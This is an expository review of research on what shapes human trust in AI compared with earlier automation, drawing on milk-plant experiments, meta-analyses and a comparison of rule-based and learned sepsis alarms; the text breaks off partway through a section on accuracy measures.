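# What shapes trust in AI: human, context and technology factors, and why the technology factors are harder than in other automation

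## Trust in machines and the three groups of factors

Psychologists and engineers who study trust in automation want to know how people decide when to depend on a machine. Early on, they studied autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. Many now work on artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots, fact-checking tools and self-driving cars. They still have much the same practical worry, that people follow machines that are wrong and ignore ones that are right.

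*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, defines automation as any technology that selects data, processes information, makes decisions or controls something. That includes chatbots as well as autopilots. Researchers disagree about whether trust in AI works differently from trust in other automation, and the answer may depend on whether the influence on trust comes from the person, the situation or the machine.

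### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Someone who loses nothing if a machine fails has no need to trust it. They argue that trust matters most when a machine is too complex for its user to understand completely and no written procedure covers the situation.

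An older definition comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which deals with people at work, such as managers, employees and mentors. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor that party. The definition covers only parties that seem to act by their own will, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it in this sense. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman argued that people seem trustworthy mostly because of their ability, benevolence (wanting to do the truster good) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts), and that trust also depends on the truster's own propensity to trust. Lee and See found counterparts for machines in performance (what the automation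 does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

The two definitions place trust at different stages before action. Willingness is an intention, whereas Lee and See treated trust as an attitude, which comes before intention. They borrowed a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They separated trust from use because an operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, yet leave it off because there is no time to engage it or doing so is not worth the effort. A researcher who treats switching it on as trust will mistake the effects of workload and self-confidence for trust. Mayer and colleagues guarded against a similar confusion by separating the willingness to take a risk from actually taking it. They proposed that people take the risk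 when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive.

Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, and perceived trustworthiness is how far people think it does. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Engineers may be able to build a safe and reliable system, but they cannot program trust into it, because people form their impressions from limited cues and interpret even objective features in their own way. Reliance is acting on a system's output or handing it a task, whatever one's attitude to it. Perceived trustworthiness normally leads to trust, and trust to reliance, but either step can fail.

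*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) gives an everyday example from interviews with students about answers from AI systems and human experts. The students had a low opinion of the AI ("It's terrible at math") but still used it for homework late at night: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Perceived trustworthiness and trust were both low, but reliance was high because nobody else was available. The students trusted human experts more but turned to them less. The AI's actual ability is separate from how the students perceived it. If it was good at the problems, they had misjudged it, but this didn't affect whether they used it.

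Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, because trust requires a party that can be moved by goodwill or can honour a commitment. Everett and colleagues reply that even if the philosophers are right, people may still treat AI as something to trust, so the psychological question remains open. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Research on what shapes trust in AI concerns this psychological sense of the word.

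### Why the aim is calibrated trust

Lee and See begin with cases in which people trusted automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take over while it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, so they lost part of their benefit.

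The usual aim is therefore calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Too much trust can lead to overreliance, where people follow the system when it is wrong, and too little can lead to underreliance, where they ignore it when it is right. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for much the same failures.

Besides a correct overall level of trust, Lee and See ask for resolution and specificity. Resolution means that a large change in a system's capability produces a large change in trust. Specificity means that trust differs between functions of the same system and between moments. Suppose a translation program is excellent in French and poor in Finnish. A user who trusts it moderately in both languages has about the right level of trust on average, but trusts it too little in French and too much in Finnish.

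Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, criticize some researchers for still aiming for maximum trust whatever the technology. Such trust would be justified only if a machine never failed, which they regard as out of reach for complex systems. As automated driving becomes more reliable, they expect drivers to misjudge its limits more often and to underestimate the chance of a failure. Whether too much or too little trust is the greater risk depends on the design. Too much trust can cause a crash if the driver must supervise the car at all times. If the car never needs to hand control back, the larger risk is that people trust it too little and leave a useful system unused.

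### Three groups of factors, and three layers of trust

A common way to organise the influences on trust is to sort them by where they come from.

Human-based factors are the user's general readiness to trust, personality, culture, knowledge and experience. Lee and See report a study in which pilots, who were accustomed to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

Context-based factors come from the situation and include the task, the stakes, the workload, colleagues and institutions. People trust an engineer they have never met because they know that engineers are educated and regulated, an example Lee and See take from research on organisations.

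Technology-based factors are what the system brings. Four of them recur in discussions of AI:

- accuracy, the share of cases, in a stated set of cases, that a system gets right;
- reliability, or whether it keeps performing as expected over time and across conditions;
- transparency, how far people can see what a system is, how it was made and what it is doing;
- explainability, how far people can get understandable reasons for a particular output.

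Each group includes very different factors. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey of 2,187 adults in China that covered 19 factors, six about the person, five about the context and eight about the AI. The AI factors were warmth, competence, robustness, transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy protection and resemblance to humans. This group had the strongest association with trust, and warmth and competence ranked highest. An earlier meta-analysis of robot studies by Hancock and colleagues, summarised in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, similarly found that the robot and its performance mattered most.

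Participants in the survey answered about AI in general, and every measure was a self-report, so the survey's technology factors are perceptions of the technology. People who think AI is warm and competent also tend to report trusting it, but the survey did not measure how competent any system was. The ranking also doesn't show whether the same factors would rank the same way for a lift or an autopilot.

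Hoff and Bashir proposed a different arrangement in *Trust in automation* (2015). They collected experiments from January 2002 to June 2013 in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal and the experimenters related trust, or trust-related behaviour, to some other variable. They found 127 eligible studies in 101 papers and used them to build a model with three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust automation. Situational trust is specific to a particular occasion. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, and it has an initial part, formed before first use, and a dynamic part, formed during use. The table shows the layers, as Walker and colleagues explain them, beside the three groups.

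| Layer | What goes into it | Where it falls in the three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Culture, age, gender, personality | Human-based |
| Situational | The task and surroundings, the user's self-confidence, the system's behaviour on that occasion | Mostly context-based, with some of both other groups |
| Initial learned | What the user has read, heard or experienced before first use | Mostly human-based, with some context |
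| Dynamic learned | What the user concludes from using the system | Human-based and technology-based together |

Only the first row is a clean match. No layer covers the technology alone, because the model describes trust inside the user. A system's performance can affect that trust only once the user has seen or heard of it, so learned trust mixes the user's experience with the system's performance.

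A driving study that Walker and colleagues describe shows how hard it can be to separate human-based from technology-based factors. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, read the manual and then drove a set route ten times within two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. This was the effect of both experience, a human-based factor, and a system that worked, a technology-based one. Ten drives with a faulty system would presumably have ended in less trust, and drivers could have learned little about a good system without using it.

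Learned trust mixes the effects of the user and the machine, which makes it hard to say that one group of factors carries over to AI and another does not. If trust in a chatbot grew or collapsed at a different pace from trust in cruise control, we would see the difference in learned trust but not know whether it came from the users or the machine. To separate them, an experimenter has to hold one fixed and vary the other.

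Walker and colleagues also object that the model has no clear line between situational and learned trust, since people build learned trust from a series of situations. They report that researchers use the two terms interchangeably. They prefer to divide the development of trust by time, into the expectations a person has before using a system and the calibration that follows during use.

### How researchers measure trust

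Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people, with a single question or a questionnaire of many items. Everett and colleagues point out that such questionnaires often mix questions like "Do you trust ChatGPT?" with questions like "Is ChatGPT reliable?", and so combine trust with perceived trustworthiness. The Chinese survey's trust scale went further by including an item on willingness to let AI make all decisions, which is closer to an intention to rely on AI than to an attitude.

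Other measures of trust are behavioural. In advice-taking experiments, researchers record whether participants accept a system's recommendation or shift their own answer towards it. In delegation experiments, they record whether participants hand the decision over or keep it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) takes up a long-standing account that people tend to delegate when their trust in the automation exceeds their confidence in themselves. On this account, a person with little trust in a system may still hand it a task if they have even less confidence in themselves.

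People can now also delegate whole errands, such as booking a flight, to AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) treats this kind of delegation as different from taking advice. In most earlier experiments, people made the decisions themselves, on tasks the researchers had chosen, so the results may not apply to agents.

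People who trust a system less might be expected to check it more, so checking can serve as an inverse measure of trust. Researchers on automated driving record how often drivers look up to monitor the car, and Walker and colleagues cite work that found a strong relationship between this and reported trust. Checking is harder to observe with chatbots. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that a conversation log preserves what users write next but reveals little about their private beliefs and later decisions. If a user looks the answer up elsewhere, the log may not show it.

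These measures can disagree, sometimes badly. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant at 2.5 on a seven-point scale of reliability, but then followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), stated trust correlated moderately with following the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. Participants who trusted it less made more use of the underlying evidence (r = −0.29). One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

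Everett and colleagues also cite research showing the reverse mismatch, in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or think using it is risky. A finding that some feature "increases trust" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the researchers asked people if they trusted the system or observed whether they used it.

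Even with a good measure of reliance, a researcher can judge whether the reliance was wise only by also knowing whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives a reason to keep these questions separate: a person may trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice.

### The claim about AI and its rivals

The claim that the technology factors are harder in AI than in other automation depends on a contrast between AI and rule-based automation. Designers of rule-based automation write down the machine's behaviour as explicit rules or control laws. A simple example is a thermostat that turns on the heating below a set temperature. An engineer with the design documents can in principle trace what such a machine does to one of those rules.

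A learned system gets its behaviour from parameters, numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data. Its developers choose the data and the procedure but do not write out the individual decisions. The language models behind current chatbots are learned systems.

In *Trust in AI*, a review of 329 papers, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) divide the factors that influence trust in technology into human-based, context-based and technology-based groups. They write that the first two groups have "more or less similar" effects whatever the technology is. For instance, a person with a trusting stance will be readier to accept and depend on new technologies in general. They consider the technology-based factors of AI "unique and usually more challenging", even compared with those of rule-based automation, because an AI system can make new decisions based on its training data. Accuracy,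 reliability, transparency and explainability therefore become extremely important in determining how trustworthy the system is.

This is two claims, and either could be true without the other. "Challenging" could also mean that it is harder for engineers to establish that a learned system is accurate and reliable, or that it is harder for users to judge whether it is. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Afroogh and colleagues make the claim in their introduction as a starting point for the review, not as a finding. The definition of trust they quote there also mixes attitudes with behaviour, since it includes believing a system's suggestions, sharing tasks with it and supporting the technology.

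There are three competing views on how trust in AI compares with trust in earlier automation. The continuity view is that both follow the same rules. The learned-systems view, held by Afroogh and colleagues, is that learning from data makes the technology-based factors harder, while the human-based and context-based factors carry over from earlier automation. The social view is that people respond to AI partly as they would to a person, so the human-based and context-based factors change as well. Everett and colleagues collect evidence that supports this view.

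## The case that AI is one more kind of automation

According to the continuity view, people come to trust or distrust an AI system the same way they did autopilots and factory controllers. They watch what it does, form some idea of how it works and what it is for, compare it with their own ability, and change their minds when it fails. If so, decades of experiments on automation also apply to AI. In the lecture *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens draws mostly on aviation to describe "enduring truths" from over 50 years of research, and extends the lessons to AI and machine learning.

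### Experiments in a simulated milk plant

Much of the early evidence comes from a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. Jieun Lee, who reprogrammed the simulation to repeat the original experiments, describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk collects in a main vat, and a pump moves it through a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the main vat for another pass, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. They can either type in a target for the pump or switch it to automatic, which makes the pump match the flow of milk into the plant.

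The simulation lets researchers decide when the pump goes wrong and by how much. They can also record whether operators take manual control and compare this with how much trust the operators report.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to independent components.

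John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, describes four experiments with a semi-automatic version of the plant. Lee also co-wrote Lee and See, and his 1992 and 1994 papers with Moray belong to the same line of work. In the first experiment, faults continued to affect trust over several trials. Lee and See report that in this and similar studies, trust fell after a temporary fault and then recovered. When a fault was permanent, trust kept falling until the operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

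Lee and See say that a first-order differential equation can describe these changes. In its simplest form, such an equation is

dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ

where T is the operator's current trust and T* is the level that the machine's present behaviour would eventually produce. Trust moves fastest when it is furthest from T*, and the time constant τ sets the pace. After a time τ it has covered about 63% of the distance, and after 2τ about 86%. An operator with a large τ will still trust a pump for some time after it has become unreliable, and will still distrust it for some time after a repair.

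Operators' self-confidence, as well as their trust, helped explain when they used the automatic controllers. In the second experiment, John Lee also asked operators how confident they were in their own manual control. He fitted a time-series model, which predicts behaviour at each point from how the variables have changed up to then. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. Operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and automatic control when their self-confidence was low. The third experiment gave the same result with different faults, and the individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. Some of the model's fit may reflect habit, since people often stay in the mode they are already using.

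Self-confidence matters outside the milk plant too. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers who knew the city than among those who did not. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Low self-confidence may also help explain why the student who called AI terrible at maths still used it when stuck at 2 AM.

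In later work, Wickens notes that the correlation between trust and use is positive but often low. People do a task themselves if they enjoy it, even when they trust the automation, and they use automation they distrust if their workload is high or their employer requires it. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, a later dissertation, describes a small number of studies of automation that people can switch on and off. In those studies, trust and self-confidence together affected whether people used the automation, but its accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not.

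### What the old experiments would predict about AI

On the continuity view, these results explain much of what people do with AI without a special theory of learned systems. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but consistent fault, and that people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A chatbot that occasionally invents a source makes unpredictable errors. The old experiments suggest that these errors will reduce trust more than their number alone would, and that users will cope better with a weakness they know about, such as poor arithmetic.

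The experiments also show why two people may end up with opposite habits. Someone who starts with slightly more trust in a machine may switch it on, see it work and trust it more, while someone who starts with slightly less may never switch it on and so never find out that it works. Lee and See suggest that this is partly why trust does not fully recover when a machine becomes reliable again, since operators who have switched to manual control can no longer see what the automatic controller would do.

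The strength of this effect depends on whether people can watch the machine without relying on it. A pilot can look at a system that marks possible targets and still check the raw data, but an operator cannot observe an automatic pump controller while running the pump by hand. AI systems include both kinds. A user can read a chatbot's answer and ignore it, but can see how well an AI agent books flights only by letting it book one. On the continuity view, a booking agent may have more in common with the pump controller than with a chatbot, even if the same language model runs both the agent and the chatbot.

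One part of the early research has not held up well. Muir proposed that trust in a machine develops as it does between people, resting first on predictability (whether the machine acts consistently), then on dependability (whether one can rely on it as a whole), and finally on faith that it will cope with situations nobody has yet seen. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, with faith as the best predictor of trust at the start. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students in Japan and found that dependability was the best predictor throughout. A later experiment with engineering students produced mostly the same result, though faith became the best predictor once the students understood all the subsystems.

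The milk plant was much the same in all these experiments, so the different results may come from the participants, their culture or the technology they had grown up with. If chatbot users today behave differently from the operators of around 1990, the cause could be thirty years of change in people and their culture rather than AI. For the same reason, an old finding may no longer hold.

### Performance, process and purpose

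Lee and See's three bases of trust provide a general theory to support the view that AI is one more kind of automation. Each basis is a kind of information people use to decide whether to trust a machine.

Performance covers what the automation does now and has done before, including its reliability, predictability and ability. For the operator of the milk plant, this mainly means whether the pump keeps the flow where it should be.

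Process is how well the machine's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Operators tend to trust a machine if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem right for the job.

Purpose is the extent to which people use the machine for what its designers intended. Operators can judge this only if someone has told them that intended use.

People also infer one basis for trust from another. An operator who sees the pump hold a steady flow may conclude that its control method is sound, and one who knows what the designers wanted can guess how it will behave. Trust is usually sturdier when it rests on several bases. It suffers when they conflict, as when a machine's behavior does not fit its stated purpose.

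People can learn these things in different orders. Lee and See think that Muir and Moray's operators began with faith because they had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it perform. Many people likewise read what a company says its new AI product is for before they try it.

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies the three bases to medical AI without changing them. Performance means the system's diagnostic accuracy, robustness and reliability. Process means whether it follows established procedures and safeguards. Purpose means whether it puts the interests of patients and staff first, for instance by being honest about uncertainty.

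Wong and colleagues also describe underreliance and overreliance in medical software that hospitals used before the present generation of AI. Early programs checked prescriptions against fixed rules and produced so many unspecific warnings that clinicians overrode many of them. In radiology, doctors who relied too much on computer-aided detection sometimes read images less well. However, Wong and colleagues think that learning from data, autonomy and adaptation call for a fundamental rethinking of trust, so they do not hold the continuity view themselves.

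The three bases fit AI well, but this does little to show that AI is like automation in particular. Lee and See used them to sort the components of trust named in 14 earlier works, most of which were about trust between people, including managers and romantic partners. Categories broad enough to cover trust in both people and machines would probably fit any new technology. The bases also describe what information people need, but not how easily they can get it. A milk pump has one job, and its operator soon sees whether it is doing it. A general-purpose chatbot has thousands of possible jobs, and knowing what its designers intended hardly narrows them down.

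### Older automation was opaque too

Pilots found automation hard to understand long before chatbots, although people often say AI is different because nobody can see why it does what it does. An airliner's flight management system is a computer that guides the aircraft along a programmed route and has many modes of operation. Crews sometimes found the aircraft doing something they had not expected, although nothing had broken. Sarter and Woods studied these cases and called them automation surprises. Wickens sums up the problem as pilots asking what the system is doing and why.

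In the lecture, Wickens shows a display designed to make this clearer, and it illustrates how such a surprise could arise. The crew has dialled in the altitude that air traffic control has cleared, about 25,000 feet, but the flight management computer also holds a restriction that the aircraft must cross a certain point on the route at 3,500 feet. The computer's target takes priority for now, so the aircraft will go to 3,500 feet first and climb to 25,000 feet afterwards. To a pilot who has forgotten the restriction, the aircraft will seem to be ignoring its instructions, even though the computer has followed its rules correctly.

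Wickens therefore counts three things as automation failures: broken hardware, faulty software, and automation that does not do what a person expects because their mental model of it is wrong. The third kind can occur in automation that does not learn from data. A flight management system follows written rules, but it has millions of lines of code, and a pilot with seconds to act cannot trace its behaviour to one of them.

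The remedies also look familiar. Wickens recommends teaching people beforehand how the automation works and when it could fail. During use, the system can show how confident it is, explain its reasoning or let people check the raw data. Of 15 reviewed studies of such measures in automation, 12 found that they reduced the harm from failures, and none found that they increased it. These results don't settle whether explanations from AI also help people judge when to trust it.

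Still, Wickens describes machine learning as "particularly" opaque. The comparison with aircraft is strongest for users, who can find both kinds of system baffling. It is weaker for the people who build and certify them. After an automation surprise, engineers can usually find the rule that produced it, tell pilots about it and change the display. Proponents of the continuity view still need to show that developers of learned systems can do the same.

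### The pooled evidence

Four meta-analyses, which average the effects found across many studies, make it possible to compare robots, automation and AI. They use two kinds of measure.

Some studies compare groups, such as people who used a reliable robot and people who used an unreliable one. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average trust divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread. If the averages are 5 and 4 and the standard deviation is 2, d is 0.5. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a slight correction for small samples.

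Other studies measure two things in the same people and report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to +1. A positive r means people who score higher on one tend to score higher on the other. The square of r is the share of variation the two have in common, so an r of 0.24 corresponds to about 6% and an r of 0.70 to about 49%. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) treat a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For r, the corresponding values are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40.

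*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) extended the work on robots to automation in general. Kaplan and colleagues published a meta-analysis for AI in 2023. Yu's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (2025), includes a larger one, with 592 effect sizes from 120 separate studies.

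| Meta-analysis | Technology and evidence | The person | The machine | The situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues | Robots; 69 correlations, 47 experimental effects | r 0.09; d −0.02 | r 0.24; d 0.67 (performance alone: r 0.34; d 0.71) | r 0.11; d 0.47 |
| Schaefer and colleagues | Automation; 63 correlations, 164 pairwise effects | r 0.16; g 0.49 | r 0.41; g 0.53 | Too few results |
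| Kaplan and colleagues | AI; 65 articles | Significant predictor | Significant predictor | Significant predictor |
| Yu | AI; 104 articles, 592 effect sizes | Propensity to trust: r 0.25 | Performance: r 0.24; transparency: r 0.26; perceived ability: r 0.70 | Social influence: r 0.57; task risk: r 0.03 |

Yu's correlations include a correction for measurement error, which tends to make them larger. "Social influence" is how strongly people believe that others who matter to them think they should use AI.

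Much of the table fits the view that AI is one more kind of automation. The machine's characteristics are correlated with trust in all four rows, and in the robot and automation studies the correlations are stronger than for the person's characteristics. The high figure for perceived ability is also similar to the result from the milk plant, where operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

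The evidence on which factors matter most is mixed. In Schaefer and colleagues' correlational studies, the machine matters far more than the person (0.41 against 0.16), but in their group comparisons the two are almost equal (0.53 against 0.49). Yu's results do not put the machine first, since social influence has more than twice the correlation with trust that performance has. Among characteristics of the person, a favourable attitude to technology in general has the highest correlation, at 0.65. Apart from whether a human or an AI does the task, features of the task hardly matter on average.

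The categories also differ in content. Hancock and colleagues' 0.11 is for environmental factors such as teamwork, culture and the type of task, while Yu's 0.57 is for social influence, so the two figures don't show that the situation matters five times as much for AI as for robots.

Yu's figure for performance combines accuracy and reliability with users' opinions about whether an AI is easy to use and helps them do better work. The average correlation between performance and trust was 0.36 in correlational studies but only 0.15 in experiments. Participants in a correlational study often rate both the system and their trust in it, and someone who likes AI may rate both highly. In an experiment, the researcher controls how well the system performs, so the result is better evidence of cause and effect. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how much performance affects trust,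 and it corresponds to only about 2% of the variation in trust.

A correlation of 0.15 is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.3, less than half of the 0.71 for robot performance. This might mean that people respond less to the performance of AI, but the robot figure rests on only two studies, and the size of an effect depends on how big a difference the experimenters created. Comparing a robot that nearly always works with one that usually fails will produce a larger d than comparing two robots of almost equal quality. The meta-analyses average over these differences in study design.

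Results for AI also vary widely. Yu estimates that the true correlation between performance and trust lies between −0.09 and 0.56 in 80% of settings. The corresponding average for robots (0.34) and the average for automation-related factors in general (0.41) both fall within this range. The averages for robots, automation and AI differ less than the results of individual AI studies do, which is consistent with the view that AI is one more kind of automation but doesn't confirm it. A proper test would keep the task and the pattern of errors the same, and vary only whether the system followed written rules or had learned from data. Comparing a meta-analysis of robot studies with a separate one of AI studies cannot replace such a test.

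The evidence is also old for a fast-moving technology. Hancock and colleagues used studies published between 1996 and 2010. Yu's search ended in April 2023, only months after the release of ChatGPT, and Yu says the meta-analysis does not cover generative AI. Most of the systems in these studies did one narrow job, so they may have resembled earlier automation more than current language models do.

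Part of the learned-systems view could still be true even if the numbers matched perfectly. An effect size measures how strongly trust is associated with performance, or changes with it, but it doesn't measure how hard it was to find out how well the system performs. In the milk plant, the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the pump because they had created the faults themselves. The correlation could be the same for a system that engineers can check in an afternoon and for one whose reliability nobody knows how to establish.

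## The case that learning from data makes the technology harder to trust

People who hold the learned-systems view argue that when a system gets its behaviour from data, both its builders and its users find it harder to tell how good it is. Because this argument is about the machine, they can accept nearly everything the milk-plant experiments showed about operators.

Siau and Wang (2018) gave an early version of the argument in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Robotics*. They wrote that characteristics of the person and the environment have roughly similar effects on trust in humans, AI systems and organisations. For example, people more easily trust a technology from a reputable institution than a similar one from an institution without that reputation. They argued that the characteristics of the technology differ because AI has many new features. Afroogh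 and colleagues later made almost the same claim and added the comparison with rule-based automation.

Many of the features on Siau and Wang's list have little to do with learning. They include whether a robot looks like a person or a dog, how science fiction portrays AI, what other users write in reviews, and whether people fear for their jobs. Two others follow from learning. Machine-learning models are often "black boxes" whose outputs are hard to explain, and they need large datasets, which raises privacy concerns.

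Glikson and Woolley's 2020 review of research on trust in AI separates automated systems from intelligent ones. Cabiddu, Moi and colleagues draw on it in *Why do users trust algorithms?* (2022), where they describe automated systems as following programmed rules to do repetitive tasks. AI algorithms adjust their behaviour with experience, and people see them as risky because they are complex and not deterministic. Cabiddu and colleagues also write that users have no difficulty trusting automated systems, which is hard to reconcile with the paper-mill operators who rejected their controllers.

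Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 102 articles under five challenges that they consider unique to AI or worse because of it:

- transparency and explainability;
- accuracy and reliability;
- automation, where machines do work without direct human involvement;
- anthropomorphism, or humanlike design;
- the extraction of data on a mass scale.

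Automation was a challenge long before machine learning, and designers can give a humanlike voice to a machine that follows written rules. Learning does create the need for data, but the learned-systems view depends mainly on the first two challenges. The example of two hospital alarms shows how learning changes those two challenges.

### Two alarms for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that searches electronic health records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff.

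Some sepsis alarms follow a written rule, such as the SIRS criteria described in Popular Science, which count a patient as at risk if two of four signs are abnormal: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. Others are learned from data, such as the widely used Epic Sepsis Model from Epic Systems, which sells health-record software. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained and tested version 2 of this model.

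For the written rule, doctors state what should set off the alarm. Any two abnormal signs are enough, and a heart rate above 90 beats a minute counts as one. Nobody specifies how the learned alarm should get from a patient's data to a warning. Epic chose the type of model, the training settings and the inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication. Training also required identifying which past patients had had sepsis. For this the developers used Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, in a form that a computer can apply to records.

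A programmer can build the written rule in a few lines of code. To build the learned alarm, staff at Mass General Brigham matched Epic's inputs to their own records and ran the training procedure on about 250,000 hospital visits from the first five months of 2023. Training of this kind compares a model's predictions with what happened and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A common measure of error for a single patient is

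loss = −ln(p) if the patient had sepsis, and −ln(1 − p) if not

where p is the probability of sepsis that the model gives. For a patient who had sepsis, a p of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a p of 0.1 costs about 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all the past patients small.

Version 2 is a collection of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. The procedure adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' error. Together, the trees score every adult in the hospital from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

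A tester can easily prove that the program follows the written rule by trying every combination of the four signs. Each sign is either normal or abnormal, so there are 16 combinations, and 11 of them should set off the alarm. But this test doesn't show that the rule finds sepsis. Popular Science gives the example of a patient with a broken arm, a fast heart rate and fast breathing. The alarm may sound, as designed, although the patient almost certainly does not have sepsis. A hospital has to count cases to learn how often this happens.

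Counting cases is nearly the only way to check the learned alarm, because there is no written description of how it should behave. Mass General Brigham ran the alarm on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. At one possible threshold it caught 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases, but only 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, faces the same problem. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that aircraft designers normally derive requirements for each system from those for the whole aircraft, then requirements for each component, and can justify every step. They can't do this for a learned component, because the lowest-level requirement would be the trained model itself, perhaps a neural network with thousands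 of weights that nobody can trace to a higher requirement. Engineers also list the ways each part could fail, and they may be unable to identify them all for a learned component. The FAA still expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems that stay fixed in use, since these regulations require any equipment to do its job without unacceptable hazards. However, it lacks an agreed way to show that a learned system meets them.

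The effects of a change are also harder to predict with a learned alarm. If the written rule causes too many alarms, an engineer can raise the heart rate limit from 90 to 100. This can affect only patients whose heart rate lies between the two limits, and the hospital can look them up. Retraining the learned alarm can change any patient's score, including for patients on whom the old version worked well, so the hospital has to test the whole alarm again. The hospital could raise the alert threshold instead, but this would silence some correct alarms as well as false ones.

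If both alarms sound for the patient with the broken arm, an engineer can say exactly why the written rule triggered and add an exception for fractures. The engineer can also follow the learned alarm's arithmetic through every tree, but each tree adds only a little to the score, and no single tree is the mistake.

Epic did much more than edit its alarm to repair it. Version 1, released in 2018, was a single regression model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that in outside tests, the model's ability to tell patients with sepsis from the rest ranged from worse than chance to strong. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons, including that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they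 already suspect an infection, so the model may partly have detected the doctors' suspicion.

In 2022 Epic released a different type of model, which hospitals can train on their own records. It did better than version 1 on every measure at all four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. Learned systems can therefore improve after errors, but the researchers found this improvement by following 227,091 hospital visits, and an engineer could not have found it by reading the new model.

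### What learning does to the four factors

An accuracy figure for the learned alarm describes a sample of patients, and it depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested the same alarm against three established definitions. They measured the probability that the alarm gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would achieve 0.5. The result was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for a definition that hospitals use in quality reporting, and 0.85 for one designed for public-health surveillance.

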